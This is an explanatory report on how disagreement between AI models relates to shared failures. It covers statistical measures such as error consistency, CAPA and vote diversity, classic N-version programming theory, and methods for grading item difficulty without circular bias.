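# Item difficulty and where disagreement between AI models falls

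## What disagreement, joint failure and item difficulty mean

Disagreement between AI models is the extent to which two or more models respond differently to the same questions. People who rely on several models at once often measure it, because a second model can correct the first only where the two differ. High disagreement protects against joint failure, where all the models are wrong on the same question, only if the models differ on the questions that matter. A single total does not show which questions the models differ on, though people tend to treat a high total as protection.

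In this report, an *item* is one question, case or task that every model in a test receives. The *pool* is the set of models compared or used together. A *diversity score* is any single number that measures how differently a set of models behaves.

### Why people use several models

In N-version programming, which long predates language models, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. Chen and Avizienis proposed it as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) explains that the chance of a majority failing together falls exponentially as the number of versions grows, provided that each version fails rarely and independently of the rest. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether failures were independent, using programs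 by 27 programmers from two universities, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have by chance. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and obtained 48 usable versions. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

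Others use a second model as a checker. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes two modes. In Critique, one model drafts a research report and another reviews it. Council runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model on the same question and summarises where their reports agree and diverge. Microsoft says Council users can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Many people do the same by hand. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reported a survey by the research company GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders cross-checked the output of one AI tool with a different one.

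A backup is simpler, with a second model taking over when a request to the first fails. Cortecs' routing service, described in *Model Fallback*, retries a request with another model after a timeout, an outage, a rate limit or a request error. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, switches only after errors from the model's provider, according to its *Fallback Models* documentation. Neither system switches models because an answer is wrong.

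Disagreement became the usual proxy for safety in these arrangements partly because measuring it requires only the models' outputs. Counting how often models fail together also requires an *answer key*, the answers that someone has recorded as correct (which may themselves be wrong). The proxy is also sensible intuitively, since two identical copies of a model never disagree and always fail together. Zero disagreement is therefore plainly bad, but it does not follow that more disagreement is always better.

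### Two models on one test

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 multiple-choice items, each with four options. Every item falls into one of four cells.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) built the pairwise diversity scores in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* from this table. *Correctness disagreement* means that exactly one of the two models is right, which happens on 20 items. *Joint failure* means that both are wrong, which happens on 10 items. Kuncheva and Whitaker call this the double fault.

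*Answer disagreement* means that the models give different answers, whether or not either is right. It can't be calculated from the table alone. Suppose that on the 10 joint failures the models chose the same wrong option 6 times and different wrong options 4 times. Answer disagreement is then 24 items, the 20 on which one model is right plus the 4 on which both are wrong in different ways. The other 6 joint failures are cases of the *same wrong answer*, which comparing the two models' answers would not reveal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scores pairs of models by how often they agree when both are wrong. In the example that rate is 60%, whereas models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

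Correctness disagreement means little without the two models' accuracies. To count joint failures, one adds the two models' errors, subtracts their correctness disagreements and halves the result. Two models with 20 errors each and 20 disagreements have (20 + 20 − 20) / 2 = 10 joint failures, while a weaker pair with 40 errors each and the same 20 disagreements has 30. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example with three classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. If two are always right and one is always wrong, the majority vote is always right, but it becomes always wrong when a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones. One of their ten diversity scores, an entropy measure, is at its maximum in both cases.

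For a larger pool, joint failure means that every model is wrong on the same item, and the *all-wrong rate* is the share of items on which this happens. A vote can be wrong even when some models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, at least one model was right on 98.4% of items, so the all-wrong rate was 1.6%. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On roughly 14% of items, then, the vote did not produce the right answer even though at least one model had it. Failing models in that test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and wrong votes concentrated on one option can outnumber the correct votes. If the wrong votes had been spread across several options, the right answer might have won with fewer than half the votes, or there might have been no clear winner, which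 a designer can treat as a warning.

Checking one model's answers against another's works worst when both give the same wrong answer. If B answers each item without seeing A's answer and someone compares the results, the 6 silent failures in the example go undetected. The 4 joint failures with different answers prompt a second look, although neither model is right. Correctness disagreement takes effort to resolve. On 10 items B catches a mistake by A, and on another 10 it casts doubt on a correct answer. A reviewer that reads a draft, as in Critique, shares a failure when it lets an error in the draft stand. Separate answers to the same questions are only a rough guide to how often that will happen.

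What matters in a backup model depends on why the user switches to it. If the first model has an outage, the second takes over whatever items arrive, so its overall accuracy matters and its disagreement with the first model hardly does. The relevant joint failure is both services going down at once, which tests of answers don't measure. If a person switches because they noticed the first model was wrong, what matters is the second model's accuracy on the items the first got wrong. B is right on 80 of the 100 items overall but on only 10 of the 20 that A got wrong, so it would correct only half of A's errors, whether or not its own wrong answers match A's.

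### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to remove that effect. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people stumble over the same pictures. The score applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, to right and wrong answers:

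κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For A and B, observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, a positive value means more often, and a negative value less often.

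*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two models of equal accuracy as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. A and B behave as if B copied A's success or failure on 37.5% of items.

Klein and colleagues also show that κ does not fully correct for accuracy. If both models are perfect, κ is undefined, and if exactly one is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other does. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go. If one model has 95% accuracy, another has 60%, and the weaker model fails on every item that the stronger one fails, the weaker model is useless as a safeguard against the stronger one's errors, yet κ is only about 0.15. Small tests add noise. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2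 with 400 items.

The same comparison with chance works for joint failures alone. If A fails F₁ items and B fails F₂ out of T, we would expect F₁F₂ / T joint failures if their failures were independent. In the example, that is 20 × 20 / 100 = 4, against the 10 observed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used this baseline on programs written by twelve models. They found that voting among five versions gave 0.44 of the reliability gain expected from independent failures. They note that the formula assumes failures are equally likely on every test, although some tests are harder than others, so they scored ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

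Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed this in a score they named CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, with which they found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. CAPA keeps the kappa formula and redefines both of its ingredients. For each item, multiply the probability that one model gives to an option by the probability that the other gives to it, and add up the products over all options; the average over items is the observed agreement. Expected agreement becomes

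p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1 / (n − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option and n is the number of options on an item. The last factor assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Where probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option counts as 1 and the rest as 0. For A and B that makes observed agreement 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 and expected agreement 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 ≈ 0.653, so CAPA is about 0.31. Had all 10 joint failures been the same wrong answer, it would have been about 0.42, while error consistency would have stayed at 0.375.

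CAPA also depends on the probabilities that models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues give an example with two items and two options each. Both models prefer the first option on both items and are right on one. One model gives that option probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and then 0.6. Error consistency is 1.00, but CAPA is 0.21 because the probabilities differ. Someone who sees only the final answers could not tell the two models apart, and a low CAPA should not reassure anyone about the item that both got wrong. For larger pools, Goel and colleagues average CAPA over pairs, which does not give the all-wrong rate.

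### Hard, costly and ambiguous items

None of these scores reflects which items the models fail. Three properties of an item are relevant to that, and people easily confuse them.

An item is hard if those who attempt it tend to fail, so difficulty is relative to a group of test-takers. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models that simulate young readers, defines a question's empirical difficulty as the average success rate of everyone who answered it, so a higher number means an easier question. A *reference pool* is a group of models or people, other than those under test, whose results are used to grade difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) comes close to this with four models. For each model, it grades an item by the share of the other three that got it right, so a model's own answer never affects the grades of its items. Items with similar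 grades form a *difficulty band*, which an evaluator can score separately. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together.

The harm an error on an item would do depends on who acts on the answer and what they do with it, so it can't be worked out from success rates. Someone who knows how the answers will be used has to supply it, for instance as a *consequence weight*, a number for how harmful a failure on that item would be.

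An *ambiguous item* has more than one defensible answer, or gives too little information to settle on one. Such items are easy to mistake for hard ones because, if the answer key records only one of two defensible answers, every model that gives the other is marked wrong and the success rate drops. They can also increase answer disagreement even when no model has made a mistake. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures of their coding agents to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. Rewriting a specification can remove an ambiguity, but it does not make a difficult geometric calculation easier.

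Everyday cases show how the properties combine.

| Item | Hard | Costly | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France in a pub quiz | no | no | no |
| Check whether a patient's form lists a penicillin allergy | no | yes | no |
| Solve a cryptic crossword clue | yes | no | no |
| Decide whether any of a patient's eleven medicines interact dangerously | yes | yes | no |
| Choose the better of two titles for a holiday album | no | no | yes |
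| Say when a contract takes effect if it gives only the date 03/04/2027 | no | yes | yes |

Equally difficult items can differ in how much harm a wrong answer does. The penicillin check is about as easy as naming the capital of France, so joint failures on it should be rare, but one could kill someone. Joint failures on crossword clues do almost no harm, however many there are. Disagreement also varies in usefulness. Two models that pick different album titles raise the disagreement score, but this protects nobody. If they read the date in the contract differently, the reader knows to check it. If both read it as 3 April, the reader gets no hint that it might mean 4 March.

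## Why a total disagreement score can hide joint failure on hard items

### What the total settles for two models

With two models and an answer key, the total does settle how many joint failures there are. The counting rule used in the 100-item example works because adding the two models' errors counts every joint failure twice and every correctness disagreement once. As shares of the items, with error rates e₁ and e₂, correctness disagreement D and joint failure rate J, the rule is

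J = (e₁ + e₂ − D) / 2.

At fixed error rates, joint failure falls by one percentage point for every two points that disagreement rises. If several candidate partners for a model are equally accurate, the one with the highest D therefore shares the fewest failures with it. If the candidates differ in accuracy, a high D does not guarantee few shared failures. For example, a model with 5% errors and one with 25% differ in correctness on 20% of items even when the weaker model fails on every item the stronger one does.

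When both models have the same accuracy p, the formula for error consistency reduces to κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)), so κ adds no information beyond D and p. Kuncheva and Whitaker derived the same relation for larger pools, with p as the average accuracy and D averaged over pairs. None of these numbers depends on which items the models fail.

### The same total with joint failures on different items

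Suppose two pairs of models take a test with 1,000 items, 100 of them hard. The models in pair H fail together on hard items, and those in pair E fail together on easy ones.

| | Hard items | Easy items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair H**: both right | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| **Pair H**: exactly one right | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Pair H**: both wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Pair E**: both right | 0 | 850 | 850 |
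| **Pair E**: exactly one right | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Pair E**: both wrong | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each model is wrong on 50 of its pair's disagreements, which brings its total to 100 errors and its accuracy to 0.90. Both pairs therefore have D = 0.10 and κ = 1 − 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. However, the two models in pair H are both wrong on half of the hard items, while those in pair E are never both wrong on a hard item.

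Scoring each model separately by difficulty would not reveal this either, because all four models get 50% of the hard items and 94.4% of the easy items right. The pairs differ only in whether their two models fail the same hard items, so an evaluator has to count joint failures within the hard band to see the difference. On the hard items alone, κ is 1 for pair H and −1 for pair E.

The difference matters most to someone who uses a second model when the first fails. In both pairs, the second model correctly answers half of all the items the first got wrong. In pair H, those are all easy items, so the second model also fails every hard item that the first failed. In pair E, it gets all such hard items right. If errors on hard items are also more serious, pair E's advantage is even larger.

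The total does limit joint failures on hard items, since a pair with 50 joint failures can't have more than 50 on hard items. But this limit doesn't help when hard items are scarce. If only 40 of the 1,000 items were hard, a pair with the same accuracy, D and κ could fail together on all 40.

### Three or more models

With three or more models, pairwise scores do not determine how many items the whole pool fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study of 67 models, gives an example with two pools of three models. In both pools, each model is wrong on half the items, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Four equally common items are enough to build either pool. In the first, all three models are right on one item and exactly two are wrong on each of the others, so the all-wrong rate is 0. In the second, exactly one model is wrong on each of three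 items and all three are wrong on the fourth, so the all-wrong rate is 1/4.

| Item | Models wrong in pool P | Models wrong in pool Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model fails two items and each pair fails one item together. Every pair therefore has D = 0.5 and κ = 0, the value for independent models. If all three models were independent, they would all fail one item in eight on average. Because the pairwise tables are identical, no score built from them can distinguish pool P from pool Q. To tell the pools apart, an evaluator has to count how many models fail each item, which takes no more data than the pairwise scores did.

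Which pool is better depends on how someone uses the answers. A person who can recognise a right answer among the models' answers would get every item right with pool P and three out of four with pool Q. Under a majority vote, pool Q does better. It still gets three items right, while pool P gets only item 1, because on each of the others two wrong models outvote the right one.

Averaging over pairs loses more information. Ten models form 45 pairs. If two models are copies of each other and the other 44 pairs each disagree on 20% of items, average disagreement is still 19.6%, even though a user who picks the two copies will see no disagreement between them.

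### Disagreement from guessing

Models that don't know the answers can disagree a great deal. Two models that guess at random among ten options give different answers 90% of the time and are both wrong 81% of the time. On 100 such items, we would expect the following:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| Exactly one right | 18 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 72 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 |

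Both models are wrong in four out of five disagreements. Correcting for chance does not reveal this, since κ and CAPA are both zero for these models. Those scores are accurate because the models guess independently, but anyone who reads a low score as a sign of safety would be badly misled.

Disagreement still flags 90 of the 99 items where at least one model is wrong. It is much less useful for finding the right answer, because at least one model gives that answer on only 19 items.

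Guessing can even make the location of disagreement look ideal. Suppose that two models know the answers to all 900 easy items in the 1,000-item test and guess among ten options on the 100 hard ones. All of their roughly 90 answer disagreements fall on hard items, where a user would most want a warning. But both models are wrong on about 81 of the 100 hard items. An evaluator who shows that answer disagreement falls on hard items therefore also has to report how often exactly one model is right on those items, and how often neither is.

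In a large pool of models, guessing can make the all-wrong rate understate joint failure too. When ten models guess among four options, all ten are wrong on only about 6% of items, because at least one usually guesses correctly. Chen notes that this tends to make all-wrong items rare in multiple-choice tests. A correct guess is still of little use to someone who can't tell which of the ten answers is right.

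### A test whose mix of items differs from use

A total disagreement score is an average over the items chosen for the test, and the models may meet a different mix in use. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on running several versions of a program side by side, gives a formula for how the overall joint failure rate depends on that mix. The inputs are divided into classes, the joint failure rate in each class is multiplied by that class's share of the inputs in use, and the results are added up.

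For pairs H and E, items are classed as hard or easy. Both pairs got the same scores on the test, where 10% of the items were hard. With other proportions of hard and easy items, their scores differ.

| Hard items in use | Pair H: D | Pair H: joint failure | Pair E: D | Pair E: joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 2.8% |

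A firm that handles routine cases itself and gives its models only the hard ones might be close to the bottom row, where the models in pair H fail together nine times as often as those in pair E. In a job with hardly any hard items, pair E has eleven times as many joint failures as pair H. Nobody could work out either result from the total disagreement score on the original test.

Reweighting in this way works only if the items in each class resemble those that will turn up in use, since performance on hard geometry problems is weak evidence about performance on hard contracts. The evaluator must also count joint failures in each class instead of multiplying the two models' failure rates there. Littlewood and colleagues expect the product to be too low in most cases, because difficulty also varies within a class.

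They also split the overall joint failure rate of 5% into three parts, which are the same for pairs H and E. Independent failures would account for 1 percentage point, 1.8 points arise because both models do worse on hard items than on easy ones, and the remaining 2.2 points come from overlap within the two bands. An analysis that separates the effect of difficulty from other overlap can therefore still miss the difference between the pairs, unless it reports the joint failure rate for each band.

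### Why joint failures gather on hard items

So far, the examples show only that joint failures *could* fall mostly on hard items. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a reason to expect it. They imagined a population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the share of those programmers whose programs would fail on it. (Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors.)

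Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On an input with difficulty θ, each program fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². The joint failure rate in use is the average of θ² over all inputs. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate predicted if failures are independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Assuming independence therefore underestimates joint failure whenever some of these inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never spoke to one another.

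Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs and that none fail on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so if failures were independent, two programs chosen at random would both fail at a rate of 0.01² = 0.0001. The true rate is 0.5² × 0.02 = 0.005, fifty times higher. This is because if one program fails, the input must be one of the hard 2%, and the chance that the other program also fails rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

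A low failure rate does not make failures independent. If every input had a difficulty of 0.01, the mean would be the same as in the example, but the joint failure rate would be 0.0001. Failures would also be independent if every input had a difficulty of 0.4, although joint failures would then be common.

The model also shows why correctness disagreement on an item is a poor guide to the risk of joint failure. If a fraction θ of programs fail on an input, two randomly chosen programs differ in correctness with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This is 9.5% whether 5% or 95% of programs fail, but the probability that both chosen programs fail is 0.25% in the first case and 90% in the second.

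Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority votes. They had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Under this pattern, a vote among five versions fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a designer would need seventeen versions instead of five. On inputs where more than half of the programs fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong, because a larger vote is more likely to reflect the failing majority.

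*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes an experiment in which real programs behaved much as the theory would suggest. Across a million tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst passed 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

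One of the shared mistakes also shows how little disagreement can help correct failures. Two programmers overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Counting only failures from this mistake, the programs differed in correctness on 194 tests, but the less reliable program could not have corrected any of the more reliable one's failures.

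Knight and Leveson offered difficulty as one possible explanation for the overlap, but did not establish that it was the cause. They also suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind. Despite the overlap, groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

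Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the average over pairs drawn at random, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Language models also aren't random draws from a population. If two of them learned the same error from the same document, they will fail together more often than the difficulty of the items would explain. The theory gives a good reason not to assume that models fail independently, but it can't replace counting the joint failures of the models someone plans to use.

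### Models that find different items hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They allowed each method of developing a program, such as a particular programming language or way of testing, to have its own pattern of difficulty. For one program built by method A and another built by method B, the formula becomes

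joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose both methods match the earlier example, in which half of all programs fail on 2% of inputs. If the difficult inputs are the same for both, the joint failure rate is 0.005, as before. If the methods share half of their difficult inputs, the rate is 0.0025, still 25 times the 0.0001 expected under independence. It falls to 0.0001 only when they share one difficult input in fifty, and to zero when they share none. Combining two methods can therefore reduce joint failure considerably and still leave it far above the rate expected under independence.

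Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors, but the review calls that case rather contrived.

Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair can be expected to fail together less often than a pair built by one method, provided the methods are equally reliable and their patterns of difficulty differ at all. This no longer holds if one method is much worse. Its programs may tend to fail on quite different inputs, yet still fail so often on the better method's difficult inputs that two programs built by the better method would be safer. Choosing a weak second model because it often disagrees with the first carries the same risk.

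Littlewood and Miller's results are also less encouraging for voting. They found an optimal way to spread methods across versions for certain systems that need only one version to work. For systems that need two of three versions to be right, they found no simple rule that a designer could check in practice. Littlewood and colleagues add that a two-out-of-three vote can perform worse with programs built by three equally reliable methods than with three programs built by a single method.

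### Disagreement that helps or harms a vote

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, explain how disagreement can make a vote worse. Their formula applies to an odd number of models voting on items with two possible answers:

vote's error rate = average error rate of the models − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good and bad diversity both measure the share of votes that go against the majority, averaged over the whole test. Good diversity counts these votes on items where the majority is right, so the dissenting models' errors do the group no harm. Bad diversity counts them on items where the majority is wrong, so the dissenting models had the right answer but were outvoted.

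In both pool P and pool Q, the models' average error rate is 0.5 and a quarter of all votes go against the majority, so a score that adds up all the dissent can't distinguish them. But the majority vote's error rate is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in pool P, where every dissenting vote is right, and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in pool Q, where every dissenting vote is wrong.

Brown and Kuncheva's example has three classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. In the best arrangement, exactly two are right on 90% of items and none is right on the remaining 10%, so the majority vote errs 10% of the time. In the worst, all three are right on 40% of items and only one is right on the other 60%, so the vote errs 60% of the time. All three are wrong more often in the best arrangement (10% of items) than in the worst (none), so the all-wrong rate would rank the two in the wrong order.

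Under the formula, any dissent on an item that most of the pool fails counts as bad diversity for the vote. The same dissent could be very valuable to a person who checks the minority's answer, or to a system that sends split votes to an expert. Disagreement on hard items therefore protects people only if the process gives the minority's answer a chance to be chosen over the majority's.

Brown and Kuncheva also tried the formula on simulated groups of between 1 and 1,001 classifiers. Good and bad diversity varied widely among groups of three but stabilized in very large groups. The balance between the two in a small group can therefore depend heavily on the choice of models. Brown and Kuncheva presented the formula for understanding votes and found it difficult to recommend a direct way of using it to build better groups.

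### How well diversity scores predict a vote's accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether their ten diversity scores could predict how much a majority vote improves on its members. They began with artificial results for groups of three, five and nine classifiers. Within each group, the classifiers had roughly the same accuracy, and every pair was about equally dependent. Under those conditions all ten scores worked very well, with rank correlations of at least 0.93 in absolute size between score and improvement. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the groups in exactly the same order.)

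The relationship weakened when they let some pairs overlap more than others. They listed all 563 distinct ways three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 items right. For eight of the ten scores, the rank correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to 0.52. In one of these groups, average correctness disagreement was 51%, slightly more than the 48% expected from independent classifiers, and every item had at least one classifier that got it right. But the vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each classifier got alone. Above certain thresholds of diversity, the vote was certain to beat its members, but many groups fell below them.

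The scores predicted improvement less well on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier a different set of measurements. The rank correlations between the scores and the vote's improvement over the group's best classifier were only 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute size. The researchers concluded that the scores had no useful predictive value there, but noted that the votes improved little on the best classifier, so there was little improvement to predict.

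In a fourth experiment, which used groups of nine classifiers on two other data sets, the link was again generally weak. It was mostly strongest for the double fault, which is the pairwise joint failure rate, and for coincident failure diversity, which is highest when no two classifiers ever fail on the same item. In one setting the double fault had a correlation of −0.95 with the vote's accuracy. In another comparison of ten scores, Shipp and Kuncheva similarly found that only the double fault and a measure of how unevenly classifiers succeed across items had a reasonable correlation with majority votes. This did not surprise them, since both measures are indirectly connected to the group's accuracy.

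*A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, a later paper based on extensive experiments, disputes the earlier finding of no clear link between common diversity scores and a group's accuracy. The strength of the link may well depend on how people build the groups, as Kuncheva and Whitaker's own experiments suggest. But all of these studies tried to predict accuracy over a whole test. Pairs H and E have the same overall accuracy and joint failure rate, so even a score that predicted both perfectly would not show which pair fails together on the hard items.

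## Grading items by difficulty without using the models under test

To find out whether two models behave like pair H or pair E, an evaluator has to sort the items into difficulty bands and count the joint failures in each. Joint failures will gather in the hard band by definition if an item is called hard when most of the tested models got it wrong, which is the easiest way to sort. This happens even if the models fail independently and every item is equally difficult.

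### Bands made from the same results

Suppose that five models answer 1,000 equally difficult items. Each model has a 30% chance of failing each item, independently of the others, so any two models both fail on about 9% of items. An evaluator who knows none of this calls an item easy if at most one model failed it, medium if two did, and hard if three or more did. On average, the bands would look like this:

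| Band | Items | Error rate per model | Joint failure per pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 528 | 14% | 0% | −0.16 |
| Medium | 309 | 40% | 10% | −0.25 |
| Hard | 163 | 64% | 36% | −0.21 |
| All items | 1,000 | 30% | 9% | 0 |

The joint failure rate in the hard band is four times the true rate, although no item is harder than any other. Some items had three or more errors by chance, so the evaluator labelled them hard. If the models answered the same items again with fresh random errors, any two models would both fail on about 9% of the items in every band.

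Error consistency is wrong in the opposite direction. It should be zero, but it is negative in all three bands because the evaluator grouped the items by their number of failures. If one model fails an item that has exactly two failures, only one of the other four can also fail it. The same table could therefore be used to support two false claims about hard items, that the models tend to fail together and that they tend to succeed where others fail.

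Suppose the evaluator wants the joint failure rate of models A and B, and calls an item hard if most of the models used for grading failed it. Both A and B then have to be left out of the grading, not just one of them.

| Models used for grading | Joint failure of A and B on hard items |
|---|---|
| All five | 36% |
| All except A | 23% |
| All except A and B | 9% |

Leaving out model A when grading difficulty is enough to measure A's accuracy in each band. But B's failures still affect which items count as hard, so the joint failure rate of A and B stays too high until B is left out as well. For a larger pool, the evaluator has to leave out every member.

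Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinExam-10K*, tested 17 models on 10,198 practice questions for two finance qualifications. To report a model's accuracy by difficulty, they recalculate the difficulty bands from the other 16 models. There were 188 questions that all 17 models failed, and all of them are in the overall hard band. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, this follows from the scoring, since a question that no model solves gets the lowest possible score. The result is therefore not evidence that models' shared failures are concentrated on hard questions.

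Many models choose certain wrong options, so any two models' wrong answers to a question will sometimes match. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how often to expect this. They made a separate estimate for each pair of models, leaving out both and using the other 36 of their 38 models.

### Where difficulty grades can come from

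Experts can grade items before any model answers them, which avoids circularity and works for newly written tests. But their grades are often coarse and only loosely related to what models get wrong. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, human ratings of competition problems had a rank correlation of about −0.52 with models' accuracy. Using language models as the experts doesn't help much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how difficult students would find a question agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

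The time a skilled person needs can put very different tasks on one scale, from a two-minute lookup to a week of programming. This measure is especially useful for long tasks that most skilled people would eventually finish. But collecting the times means paying skilled people and deciding how to count the attempts they abandon. If only successful attempts count, the hardest tasks will look shorter than they are. Time also depends on how much work a task involves, not just how difficult it is. Copying 500 addresses takes hours but little skill, and a trick question can take seconds even though most people get it wrong.

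Human pass rates have long been a standard measure of difficulty in educational testing. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, each with an error rate from a national cohort of hundreds of thousands of people. These rates existed before anyone gave the problems to a model. When models answered without extended reasoning, the human error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy, compared with 15% for the points examiners had assigned. With extended reasoning, the figures were 18% and 5%.

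Few tests have pass rates from so many people, and those rates depend on who took the exam and how. For example, many of the Korean problems were originally multiple-choice, but Park and colleagues had the models write short answers to prevent guessing.

Structural features, such as the number of steps in a solution, take little work to measure and need no answers from people or models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) grades its questions about organisms using only biological classification and the answer key. It doesn't use rarity to grade multiple-choice items, because a common organism among three close relatives is harder to pick out than a rare one among three distant relatives.

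A plausible feature may be a poor guide to which items are difficult for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared several features with difficulty estimated from the results of thousands of models. The number of steps had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. An evaluator should therefore check a feature on each new kind of item before relying on it.

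A separate reference pool of models provides a direct measure of how difficult items are for models. Kordi and colleagues drew their pool from a public leaderboard and checked the difficulty grades on Qwen3 models, which were not in the pool. The accuracy of those models fell consistently from the easiest items to the hardest.

Models often go wrong on the same items, which is one reason to expect that a reference pool of other models can grade difficulty for the models under test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Between pairs of models, average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65, on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Shared training text could also produce this pattern, so a reference pool partly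 measures what models have all failed to learn.

Reference pools also go out of date. If the reference models are much weaker than those under test, they may fail both items that the newer models solve easily and items that the newer models can't solve, and both kinds will be graded as hard. Failures alone also can't distinguish difficult items from defective ones. Of the 1,437 hard questions in *FinExam-10K*, 1,065 lacked a text, table or other exhibit from the original exam material.

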